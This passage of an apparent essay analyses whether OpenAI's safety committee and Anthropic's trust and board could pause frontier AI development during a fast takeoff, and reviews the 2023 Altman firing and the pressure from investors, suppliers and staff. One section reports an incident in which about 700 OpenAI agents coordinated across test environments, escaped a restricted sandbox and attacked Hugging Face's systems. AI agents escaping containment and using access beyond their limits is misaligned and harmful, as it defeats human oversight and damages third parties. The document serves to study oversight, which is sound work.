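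Management's lawyers would also have good arguments. The approval right has to be consistent with the practice before the restructuring, which was mostly about launches, judging by how OpenAI (2025) described the committee that February. The words "up to and including" could also mean that halting a release is the most drastic measure the committee can take. On that reading, pausing a large training run might exceed its powers, but limiting internal use might not, since that can be much milder than canceling a launch.

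| Measure | The committee's power on the published wording |
|---|---|
| Halting a release | Express, even when the model is within the company's thresholds |
| Limiting internal deployment | Arguable, through oversight of "deployment" and the approval right |
| Pausing a training run | Arguable but weaker, through oversight of "development" and the approval right |
| Calling in outside testers | Probably, as a safeguard the committee can require |
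| Replacing the chief executive | None; the commercial board decides, and the Foundation can replace that board |

Two documents would probably settle most of this: the Foundation board's resolution of September 15, 2024, which set out the committee's authority, and the contract that creates the approval right. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the relevant parts of both and to explain what it counts as a safety and security matter. The directors can presumably read both documents already. If the wording is unclear, they would do well to fix it now, because an argument with management over what "deployment" means could take up most of the time they have to act during a takeoff.

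### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a serious safety failure in 2026 that did not involve a model release. On July 21 it disclosed that its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

According to Not For Private Gain, staff had several earlier chances to stop. In May, a team noticed that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed the evaluations three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

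All of these were decisions about internal testing, the kind that would matter most in a software-only takeoff. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems or asked it to approve the restart. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, which is sensible but comes after the decisions that mattered. The likelier problem is that nobody brought the question to the committee, rather than that it lacked the power to intervene. A power to approve decisions is of little use if staff don't know which ones need approval.

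As the committee's chair, Kolter has a legal right to attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees, and to receive whatever information that board gets. This would help the committee by keeping him as well informed as the commercial directors, though no further ahead of management than they are.

The Foundation can also demand employees, access to advanced research and use of OpenAI's models, free of charge, to support its mission. If the two sides can't agree on how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So the Foundation could probably insist on a small technical staff for the committee, with access to internal models from the day OpenAI starts using them. Not For Private Gain found no public sign of any staff dedicated to oversight. If there are none, the Foundation has apparently chosen not to ask for them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described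 the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization".

OpenAI reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, which could put this arrangement under pressure. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure made the shares hard to sell at a good price. The attorneys general could refuse. But the committee's approval right over internal deployment may be open to interpretation, and it would be better to resolve that before any such negotiation.

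### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's structure has no equivalent of the committee's power to halt a release. Control depends on who elects the seven directors, and Anthropic set out the rules in its October 2026 filing.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other shareholders, including the co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
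| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the seats the trust doesn't fill | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

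OpenAI's Class N shares give the Foundation control of the company, while Anthropic's Class N shares carry almost no votes. Anthropic's generally become voting shares if a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Amazon and Google can't use shareholder votes to choose Anthropic's directors, though they may have plenty of commercial leverage over the company.

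The single Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent even when the company issues more stock. Anthropic justifies the share by describing the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to an early copy of the filing reported in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Without the share, they would have little formal power. Dario Amodei owned only about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, though the exhibits to the filing show that he also votes the shares of two charities.

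A majority of the seven co-founders must agree on a vote before they can use the share to direct it, so Dario and Daniela Amodei need at least two others. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the share follows the split among Class A holders if there is no majority, and it disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been left in the founders' company for 90 days.

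The listing moved one board seat from investors to the founders. In the charter that loops described on October 7, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, preferred shareholders elected one, and the trust elected four. After the listing, the Class F share carries the right to fill all three seats outside the trust's control. Yasmin Razavi, the director whom the preferred shareholders chose, was still on the board in late October, but the founders would now decide whether to keep her.

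### How the trust gained its majority

Anthropic created the Class T shares in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust was to elect a growing number of directors. When Pasricha described the company's leadership in *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*, the trust controlled one of five board seats and expected to control three at an unspecified date.

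The board later grew to seven. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan and that directors chosen by the trust were now a majority. That majority lasted until Jay Kreps resigned on May 22. 杨 reported in late October that his seat was still vacant.

Outsiders have disagreed about which four directors made up the April majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's powers in August 2026, first assumed that they included Chris Liddell, although the trust was not mentioned when he was appointed in February. Kingston then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, the company's president. If that is right, the trust's majority included someone it was supposed to help oversee. In October, loops listed Amodei as one of the two directors elected by ordinary shareholders and Liddell as the trust's. loops based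 this on a reading of the charter, but had also worked out Liddell's position by elimination. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a list of seats and the dates when the trust filled them.

### Choosing directors without running the company

The trustees can give advice and choose directors, but the October filing explicitly states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Other descriptions can make the trust sound more powerful than it is. In announcing Ben Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and Bilanz reported that it can block important decisions. When the trust blocks something, it presumably does so through the directors it has elected.

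Under Delaware law, those directors must use their own judgment about what is right for the company, so the trust's trustees can't instruct them to vote for a pause. The directors must also take shareholders' returns into account, even on safety decisions, where OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider them.

The prospectus also leaves some doubt about who makes the most important decisions. Kevin Frazier, the law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit mandate in it for the board to decide whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. The board has authority over management by default, so it can make that decision without a mandate. But without one, officers judge which decisions are important enough to take to the board, and they could easily leave out internal deployment.

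Suppose the trustees learned that Anthropic had put a model in charge of most of its AI research, and they wanted the company to restrict the model. If the three directors outside the trust's control voted against the restriction, it would pass only if all four of the trust's directors voted for it. It would fail if one of the four was unconvinced or one of their seats was empty.

### Who can override or end the trust

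Accounts of how the trust can be overruled or ended seem to contradict each other. The Financial Times reported that holders of 85 percent of the voting power can end it. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. loops examined the charter as it stood earlier that month and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. loops also found a rule that nobody could convert the trust's Class T share into an ordinary share without the trust's consent.

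These claims are compatible if they describe different things. Someone trying to defeat the trust could target a single director, the Class T share or the trust agreement (the contract that sets the trustees' powers), and a different rule applies to each.

| What changes | Who has to agree | Date of the account |
|---|---|---|
| The trust agreement | A supermajority of shareholders, without the trustees' consent | 2023 |
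| The trust agreement | 75% of the voting power, or an alternative route | Rule in force until November 2025 |
| The trust agreement | 85% of the voting power | Probably the rule since then |
| The Class T share | The trust itself and supermajorities of several share classes | Charter as of October 7, 2026 |
| One of the trust's four directors | The board's nominating committee, then a vote of employees | Filing of October 26, 2026 |

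The rule most likely to matter when time is short covers one of the trust's four directors, who holds a "designated" seat. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve and send the decision to a vote of employees, as 杨 reports. Mowshowitz probably had this in mind. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, which is allowed because the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's rule that only independent directors may serve on it, according to KSL.

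Since the other three directors depend on the founders' votes, the designated director can decide whether the trust has a majority. If a director opposed a pause, the trustees could dismiss them without anyone else's approval in three of the four seats. For the designated seat, management could ask the committee to refuse the dismissal, and the company's staff would decide. Employees might well support the trust, especially if they had raised the alarm themselves. But many of them would own shares, and the vote would add days or weeks to a process that already takes too long.

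The trust could avoid most of this by putting its most safety-minded director in the designated seat while relations with management are good. Only the trust could then seek to remove that director, and the employee vote would not matter.

No one can convert the Class T share without the trust's agreement, so conversion does not threaten the trust as long as its own members support it. Lichtenberg notes that the share has no expiration date. KSL reports that if the share somehow passed to a holder who did not care about the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

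The trust is most exposed through the trust agreement, because shareholders can change its powers without asking the trustees. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe against the trustees' actions. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, records that before November 2025 such a change required 75 percent of the voting power, excluding certain shares, or alternatively majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. The 85 percent figure therefore looks like a later and stricter version. Under either figure, Anthropic accepted that a large enough group of investors could dissolve the body meant to restrain them. In a Harvard paper, Fried and Reiter judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. Fortune covered the paper in June 2026 and presented this investor power as the key difference between the two.

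The founders' new share may have changed who can end the trust. If the 85 percent needed to end it is counted across all votes, including Class F, the founders' 50.1 percent would let them stop everyone else from ending it. To end it themselves, they would need another 34.9 percent, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes, and they already own about 240 million Class A shares each. If the count leaves out Class F, as the earlier rule left out Class T, outside investors could end the trust over the founders' objections if nearly all the investors agreed.

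Either way, shareholders would have little hope of dissolving the trust in time to reverse a two-week pause. A listed company normally needs several weeks to organize a vote, and its shares are spread among many more people than before it listed. The trustees would know that a pause of several months would give shareholders time to try.

### The claim that the trust is powerless

An older essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised several of these worries before the trust had a majority. Anthropic had promised one by 2027 but had not published the rules. The essay pointed out that shareholders could rewrite the trust's powers, that nobody outside knew how many it would take, and that some shareholders could sue to enforce the trust agreement. The last point puzzled its author. One explanation is that the trust serves a purpose rather than named people, so somebody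 other than a beneficiary needs the right to sue if the trustees neglect their duties. But giving that right to the company and its long-standing shareholders lets the people the trustees are supposed to restrain take them to court.

The trust can no longer fairly be called "powerless". It gained its board majority more than half a year before 2027. The October filing confirmed that it can both elect and remove its directors, and its share of the board lasts indefinitely. Abolishing the trust now requires either its own consent or a near-consensus of voting shareholders.

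The essay's complaint about secrecy has held up better. On October 7 loops was still asking Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a voting agreement that the trust appears to be party to and that might limit whom it can appoint. More important for a takeoff, there is no public record of the trust using its power against management's wishes. Every appointment so far seems to have been friendly, and the trust left Kreps's seat empty for at least five months, which deprived it of a clear majority. It would have filled that seat first if it had intended to overrule management at short notice.

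The trust's position should strengthen over time. Once enough founders have left, the Class F share lapses and ordinary shareholders elect the other three directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. But most forecasts of a software-only takeoff put it well before the founders would retire.

### Companies with a controlling founder

At several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's rivals, founders rather than an outside body control who sits on the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, where he is also chief executive. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. All three companies give some shares more votes than others, so that founders can keep control after selling most of the company.

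The practice has become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Benzinga compared Anthropic's plan to the arrangements of Zuckerberg and Musk. The comparison is fair for general shareholder votes, where Anthropic's Class A holders can't outvote the founders, but wrong about the board, because the founders choose only three of the seven directors and no single founder controls their share.

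Directors of a founder-controlled company have the same formal authority as any others. They can vote to pause a training run or dismiss the chief executive. But the one or two people who control the company can usually replace them, sometimes by signing a document the same day, and the new board can reverse the decision before it has any effect. Directors know this when they vote. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholder is also the executive they would have to overrule.

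Alphabet differs somewhat because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not one of the controlling founders. Page and Brin could overrule him faster than any committee at OpenAI or Anthropic could overrule its chief executive, because they would not have to wait for a quorum or find new directors. This concentration of power would be an advantage if they shared the directors' concern about a model. But the structure gives them no reason to be concerned and doesn't require anyone to tell them about the directors' concern.

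When a controlling founder wants to continue the work, the directors can try to change the founder's mind, or resign and publicly explain why. A resignation would not stop the work, but it could alert governments and the company's employees to something they had no other way to learn. In a fast takeoff, that might be the most useful thing those directors could do.

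## November 2023: OpenAI's board removes its chief executive

The best-documented attempt by a frontier developer's board to overrule its chief executive was at OpenAI in November 2023. Four directors dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their seats.

Much of the detail comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But it had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, not whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

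### The board in 2023

A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed all of OpenAI, including the for-profit business that raised money from investors. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in that business but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director by signing a document, without warning or a formal meeting.

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure, which she thought could resist pressure from investors. The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting on her testimony, noted that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By late 2023, she and other directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

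The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but the investor Reid Hoffman, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left during the year. The remaining six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors without shares in the company: McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had stayed, the four votes that removed Altman would have been one short of a majority.

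### Sutskever's wait

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on October 1, 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces part of the session. He said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but would not call this planning because it was not feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after the board departures.

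At the trial the following May, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Reuters. He had said in his deposition that he wrote his memo because the independent directors asked him to, and that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Both accounts may be true, but they differ on whether he spent most of that time building a case or waiting for the votes.

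The witnesses also differ on who initiated the removal. Toner testified that it started when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). By other accounts, Murati had more or less started the internal discussion (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). The New York Times had earlier reported that Murati complained to the board about Altman's management, which she denied (Fortune, 2024).

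Murati had complained to Altman. A document dated September 30, 2022, which she apparently shared with him, says that constant panic about projects and goals was causing chaos. In recorded testimony, she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also described her concerns as "completely management related". The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman told the court he disagreed with the four witnesses, including Murati, who had accused him of lying or misleading people.

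The majority that Sutskever had waited for could easily have disappeared. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic and criticizing OpenAI. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. If Altman had replaced her with an ally, the group that removed him a month later would have had only three of six votes.

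### The memo

On the first page of his 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". He sent the board a separate memo about Brockman.

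This secrecy helped the directors reach a vote, but it may also have kept them from checking their evidence. Sutskever repeated a claim that Altman had lost his previous job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also suggested people the directors might interview, but did not know whether anyone had followed up. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

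OpenAI had a safety board, known as the DSB, that reviewed models before release. One of Sutskever's charges was that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought of sending GPT-4 Turbo through that review. Under questioning in 2025, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against it, though he had believed he knew when he made the charge.

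The charge would have been serious if the directors could have proved it. Musk's lawyers asked their hired expert, former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely said it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

### November 16 and 17

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call around noon on Friday, a few minutes before the decision took effect. Altman and Brockman both lost their board seats.

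OpenAI (2023) announced the decision publicly the same day, saying that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman was not "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. The directors wrote that they expected a seamless transition under Murati and that Brockman would stay at the company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), Brockman resigned as president within hours in response to losing his board seat. Three senior researchers also left. McCauley testified that she and other directors soon heard that Altman and Brockman were telling employees by phone that there had been "an evil coup".

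Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he did not know about the removal beforehand and thought a director should have called him. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported that he told the jury it was "amateur city". According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft first wanted to know whether the directors had discovered fraud, a security risk or an ethical violation, but never got a clear explanation. Nadella could only guess that there might have been "some jealousies".

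### The weekend

Microsoft then gave OpenAI's employees an alternative employer. Within 24 hours of the firing, its lawyers had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff. Nadella testified that Microsoft estimated the cost at almost $25 billion, including the value of the OpenAI shares employees would leave behind. He said he wanted to keep the team together and to stop Altman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk.

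Other investors, including Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Thrive Capital, also worked for Altman's return, according to press reports that week. Thrive was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt.

Meanwhile, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a later call, and Sutskever remembered Anthropic's leaders being excited but raising practical obstacles. The press reported at the time only that Dario Amodei had refused to negotiate. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors being much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately.

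In a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives argued that Altman's continued absence would destroy the company, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these qualified.

The directors lost Murati, their interim chief executive, on Sunday, November 19. According to Toner, Murati had told them that she did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could do that herself by telling the staff that her own complaints had influenced the vote. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that she could influence the outcome.

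Murati gave a different reason for her actions at a conference in June 2026, saying she moved quickly once she realized the decision could be catastrophic for the company, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report. She also testified that the board had not followed a process that people could trust. As interim chief executive she rehired Altman, and the board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

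Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. she told him that things were going very badly and that the directors had explained to her why he could not be chief executive. Altman asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. The board issued a statement standing by its decision, saying that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella that she would not put her name on it.

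### The staff letter and Altman's return

By Monday, November 20, Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's employees were signing a letter to the board in which they threatened to quit and follow the two men there. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技, and Field puts the final number above 750. The signatories criticized how the board had fired Altman and complained that it had then replaced Murati, who was the first to sign, within two days.

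Sutskever signed too. Fortune (2026) reported that he later testified he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Before the firing, he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

The removal of Altman and Brockman left four directors, so the three independents still had the legal power to outvote Sutskever after he changed his mind. During the night, Murati had told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit and did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). But early on Monday, after Sutskever had signed the letter, she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning.

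The board agreed on Tuesday, November 21, to rehire Altman. Some accounts date his return to the next day and so count five days instead of four. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. In their messages to staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review and announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

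The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without their board seats, and Altman had to accept the review. Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. It suggested 13 or 14 people for the rebuilt board, none of whom joined at first, and it objected to two other candidates because of their ties to Google and Amazon. Nadella said Microsoft could do nothing if OpenAI ignored its recommendations.

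### The outside review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of their findings, and Altman rejoined the board.

WilmerHale found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had described their reasons accurately in the announcement. It also found that they acted in a hurry, gave important partners no notice, did not investigate fully and gave Altman no chance to respond. They expected his removal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their legal discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

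A committee of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw the review. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. However, OpenAI published no full report, and Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the public never learned what had really happened. The review is therefore better evidence of the directors' haste than of Altman's conduct. Sutskever, who had good reason to defend the board's process, also called it rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

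### A quick vote after a long delay

The vote was quick, and the directors announced the decision the day after signing. Almost all of the delay came earlier, while directors slowly lost trust in Altman and while Sutskever waited for colleagues to leave. If the company had been making three years of progress per year, Sutskever's wait of at least a year would have covered at least three years of progress, and the four days the decision lasted would have covered about 12 days of progress.

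Those figures may overstate how slow a board would be in a takeoff, because the directors were not responding to a capability jump. Press reports that week linked the firing to a research project called Q*, which could reportedly do grade-school mathematics, but WilmerHale found that concerns about safety or the pace of development did not lead to the decision. Evidence of a sudden jump might have persuaded the directors, and perhaps Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, much sooner than years of small deceptions did. They might also have disagreed about what the evidence meant.

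The directors also chose their most drastic option, removing Altman. They never ordered staff to stop using a model for research or to delay a training run, so the episode does not show whether employees would have obeyed such an order from a board that kept him in his job. A narrower order would have given employees less reason to leave, and Microsoft would have had no dismissed executives to hire. But Altman, whom the directors did not trust, would have been responsible for carrying it out.

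### Why the decision did not hold

Altman's explanation is that the board had less power than its legal documents suggested. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer raised a podcast interview in which Altman said the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this its own kind of governance failure. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a company with few employees while much the same team continued the work elsewhere. Nadella testified that even if OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would still have had a stake in the technology.

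This explanation is persuasive about the final two days but less so about the first two. On Friday nobody had signed a letter, and Murati was the board's own choice to run the company. If the board's lack of power was still decisive, better preparation would not save a pause during a takeoff unless the board controlled something that departing employees could not take with them. That might be an unreleased model, which staff would lose access to when they left, provided that no partner had rights to a copy. But directors cannot shut down a training run themselves, so they would still need some employees to stay and do it.

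There is more direct evidence that the directors used their power badly. They did not verify much of Sutskever's memo, gave Nadella no clear reason and named a successor, Murati, who would not defend them. Some of the secrecy was reasonable, because telling Microsoft in advance could have alerted Altman. That reason applies much less to Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman and, by Sutskever's account, had long discussed Altman's removal with him. The directors could have asked her whether she would explain the decision to the staff, and looked for someone else if she refused.

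This might not have been enough. Murati might have defended the decision on Friday and changed her mind by Sunday, when she saw how many colleagues were ready to leave. Nadella could have made the same offer of jobs after receiving a full explanation. Still, Sutskever, WilmerHale and Nadella had different interests in the dispute and all criticized how the board handled the removal, which makes poor execution the best-supported explanation. It is also the most hopeful one for a takeoff, because a board can find a willing successor, check its evidence and draft a public explanation. But a board that began these tasks only after a warning could easily spend several weeks on them.

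A third possibility is that employees saw no safety reason to support the board. Toner testified that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. The staff had little other information, so this could have sounded like a quarrel among executives to someone training models at OpenAI.

Some directors did connect Altman's honesty with safety. McCauley said they worried about whether the board could oversee the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. These statements are compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because a director can want a truthful chief executive on the grounds that AI may become dangerous, without identifying a particular danger. But the directors did not make that argument in their announcement, and made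 it in court only years later.

If this is the right explanation, a board facing a capability jump might do better, because it could show employees a test result or an incident report. Researchers do sometimes support caution after seeing the evidence themselves, as they did before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The board might still be unable to share its best evidence widely, since details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker or a competitor. Its case might also rest on candor again. Directors who discovered that management had hidden a capability jump would know they had been misled, but it would take them much longer to learn how dangerous the model was.

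## Pressure from investors, suppliers and staff

In November 2023, investors, partners and employees pressed OpenAI's board to take Sam Altman back. Of these, only Ilya Sutskever had a vote on the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted special voting shares that make it harder for outsiders to replace their directors, but these shares don't oblige investors to provide money, suppliers to deliver chips or researchers to come to work.

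### How fast each kind of pressure works

| Pressure | Likely speed | Can special voting shares block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investors refuse new money | Days if the company is short of cash, otherwise many months | No |
| Suppliers withhold computing power | 90 days' notice in one large contract | No |
| Shareholders sue | Months or years | No |
| The share price falls | Minutes | No, but they can stop angry shareholders from replacing directors |
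| Staff quit | Days | No |
| Staff who own shares resist from inside | Days or weeks | No |

Withholding money works best against a company that is about to run out of it, and Anthropic is far from that. Its stock market listing on November 19, 2026 raised about $81 billion, and it sold another $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the total came to nearly $120 billion after the banks running the sale bought extra shares. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of this. According to Mowshowitz, it already had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public.

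Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than that, roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. These commitments presumably include the $417 billion in future leases that *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports from the October filing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, or roughly $1.4 billion a week, whether or not Anthropic is training a new model.

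The money from the listing alone would cover those 12 months about 1.7 times, so investors could not force Anthropic to end a pause of a few months by withholding money. A pause of a year or two would be much harder to sustain. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, and at that rate, paying for everything it has ordered would take more than 13 years of revenue. The company therefore has to keep growing, and customers may not keep spending more if its rivals have better models.

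Suppliers have more direct leverage. The seven private buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, and Zinner notes that five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Their new shares carry no general vote. Neither do those of Amazon, which owned 14.6 percent of the company after the offering, or Google, which owned 13.4 percent. (Amazon's stake is above the 12 percent cap it has agreed to, so the cap may count shares differently or apply later.)

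Their contracts give these companies rights that their shares do not, including over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. AMD, for example, has to buy up to another $2.5 billion of stock, but only as Anthropic receives and deploys enough of AMD's chips. A pause that slowed that deployment could delay the money. No supplier is known so far to have used such rights to influence Anthropic's decisions.

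Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. If SpaceX gave notice on the first day of a six-week pause, it would still be supplying Anthropic when the pause ended. But the threat of losing that computing power could influence directors immediately, especially since SpaceX's own AI company, xAI, could use the chips.

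Lawsuits are slower, but the listing made them much easier to start. Before the listing, shareholders had to own 2 percent of the stock to sue to enforce the balancing duty, a stake worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation that InterCapital gives. Now they need only $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the $83 offer price. Delaware's protection for informed and disinterested decisions would probably defeat a suit over a pause, but directors would still have to spend time defending themselves.

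Investors might instead sue, claiming that Anthropic had misled them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing warns AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, shareholders who lost money in a long pause could argue that Anthropic had not told them to expect one.

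### The share price and the staff

The first evidence of how the market reacts to a pause came 11 days after the listing. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights, the files that contain what it has learned, harder to steal. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

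That is encouraging, but it is only one price movement. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, and some investors may have bought for that reason. Others may have been relieved that the delay was so short. The announcement also came from the chief executive, and shareholders might react very differently to directors who had overruled him, as OpenAI's investors did in 2023.

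Employees can act almost as fast as the market, and no class of shares can stop them from leaving. Many also own stock, so they lose money when the price falls, even if they keep their jobs. In their Harvard paper, Fried and Reiter cite an argument that such employees are "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the mission.

Staff could also push a board toward a pause, because some of Anthropic's staff want the company to slow down. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with it in recent months. Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety, spoke to a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

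How a board designs a pause also affects whether employees stay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and it is moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that build its models. Researchers have less reason to leave if they are reassigned than if their chief executive has just been fired.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

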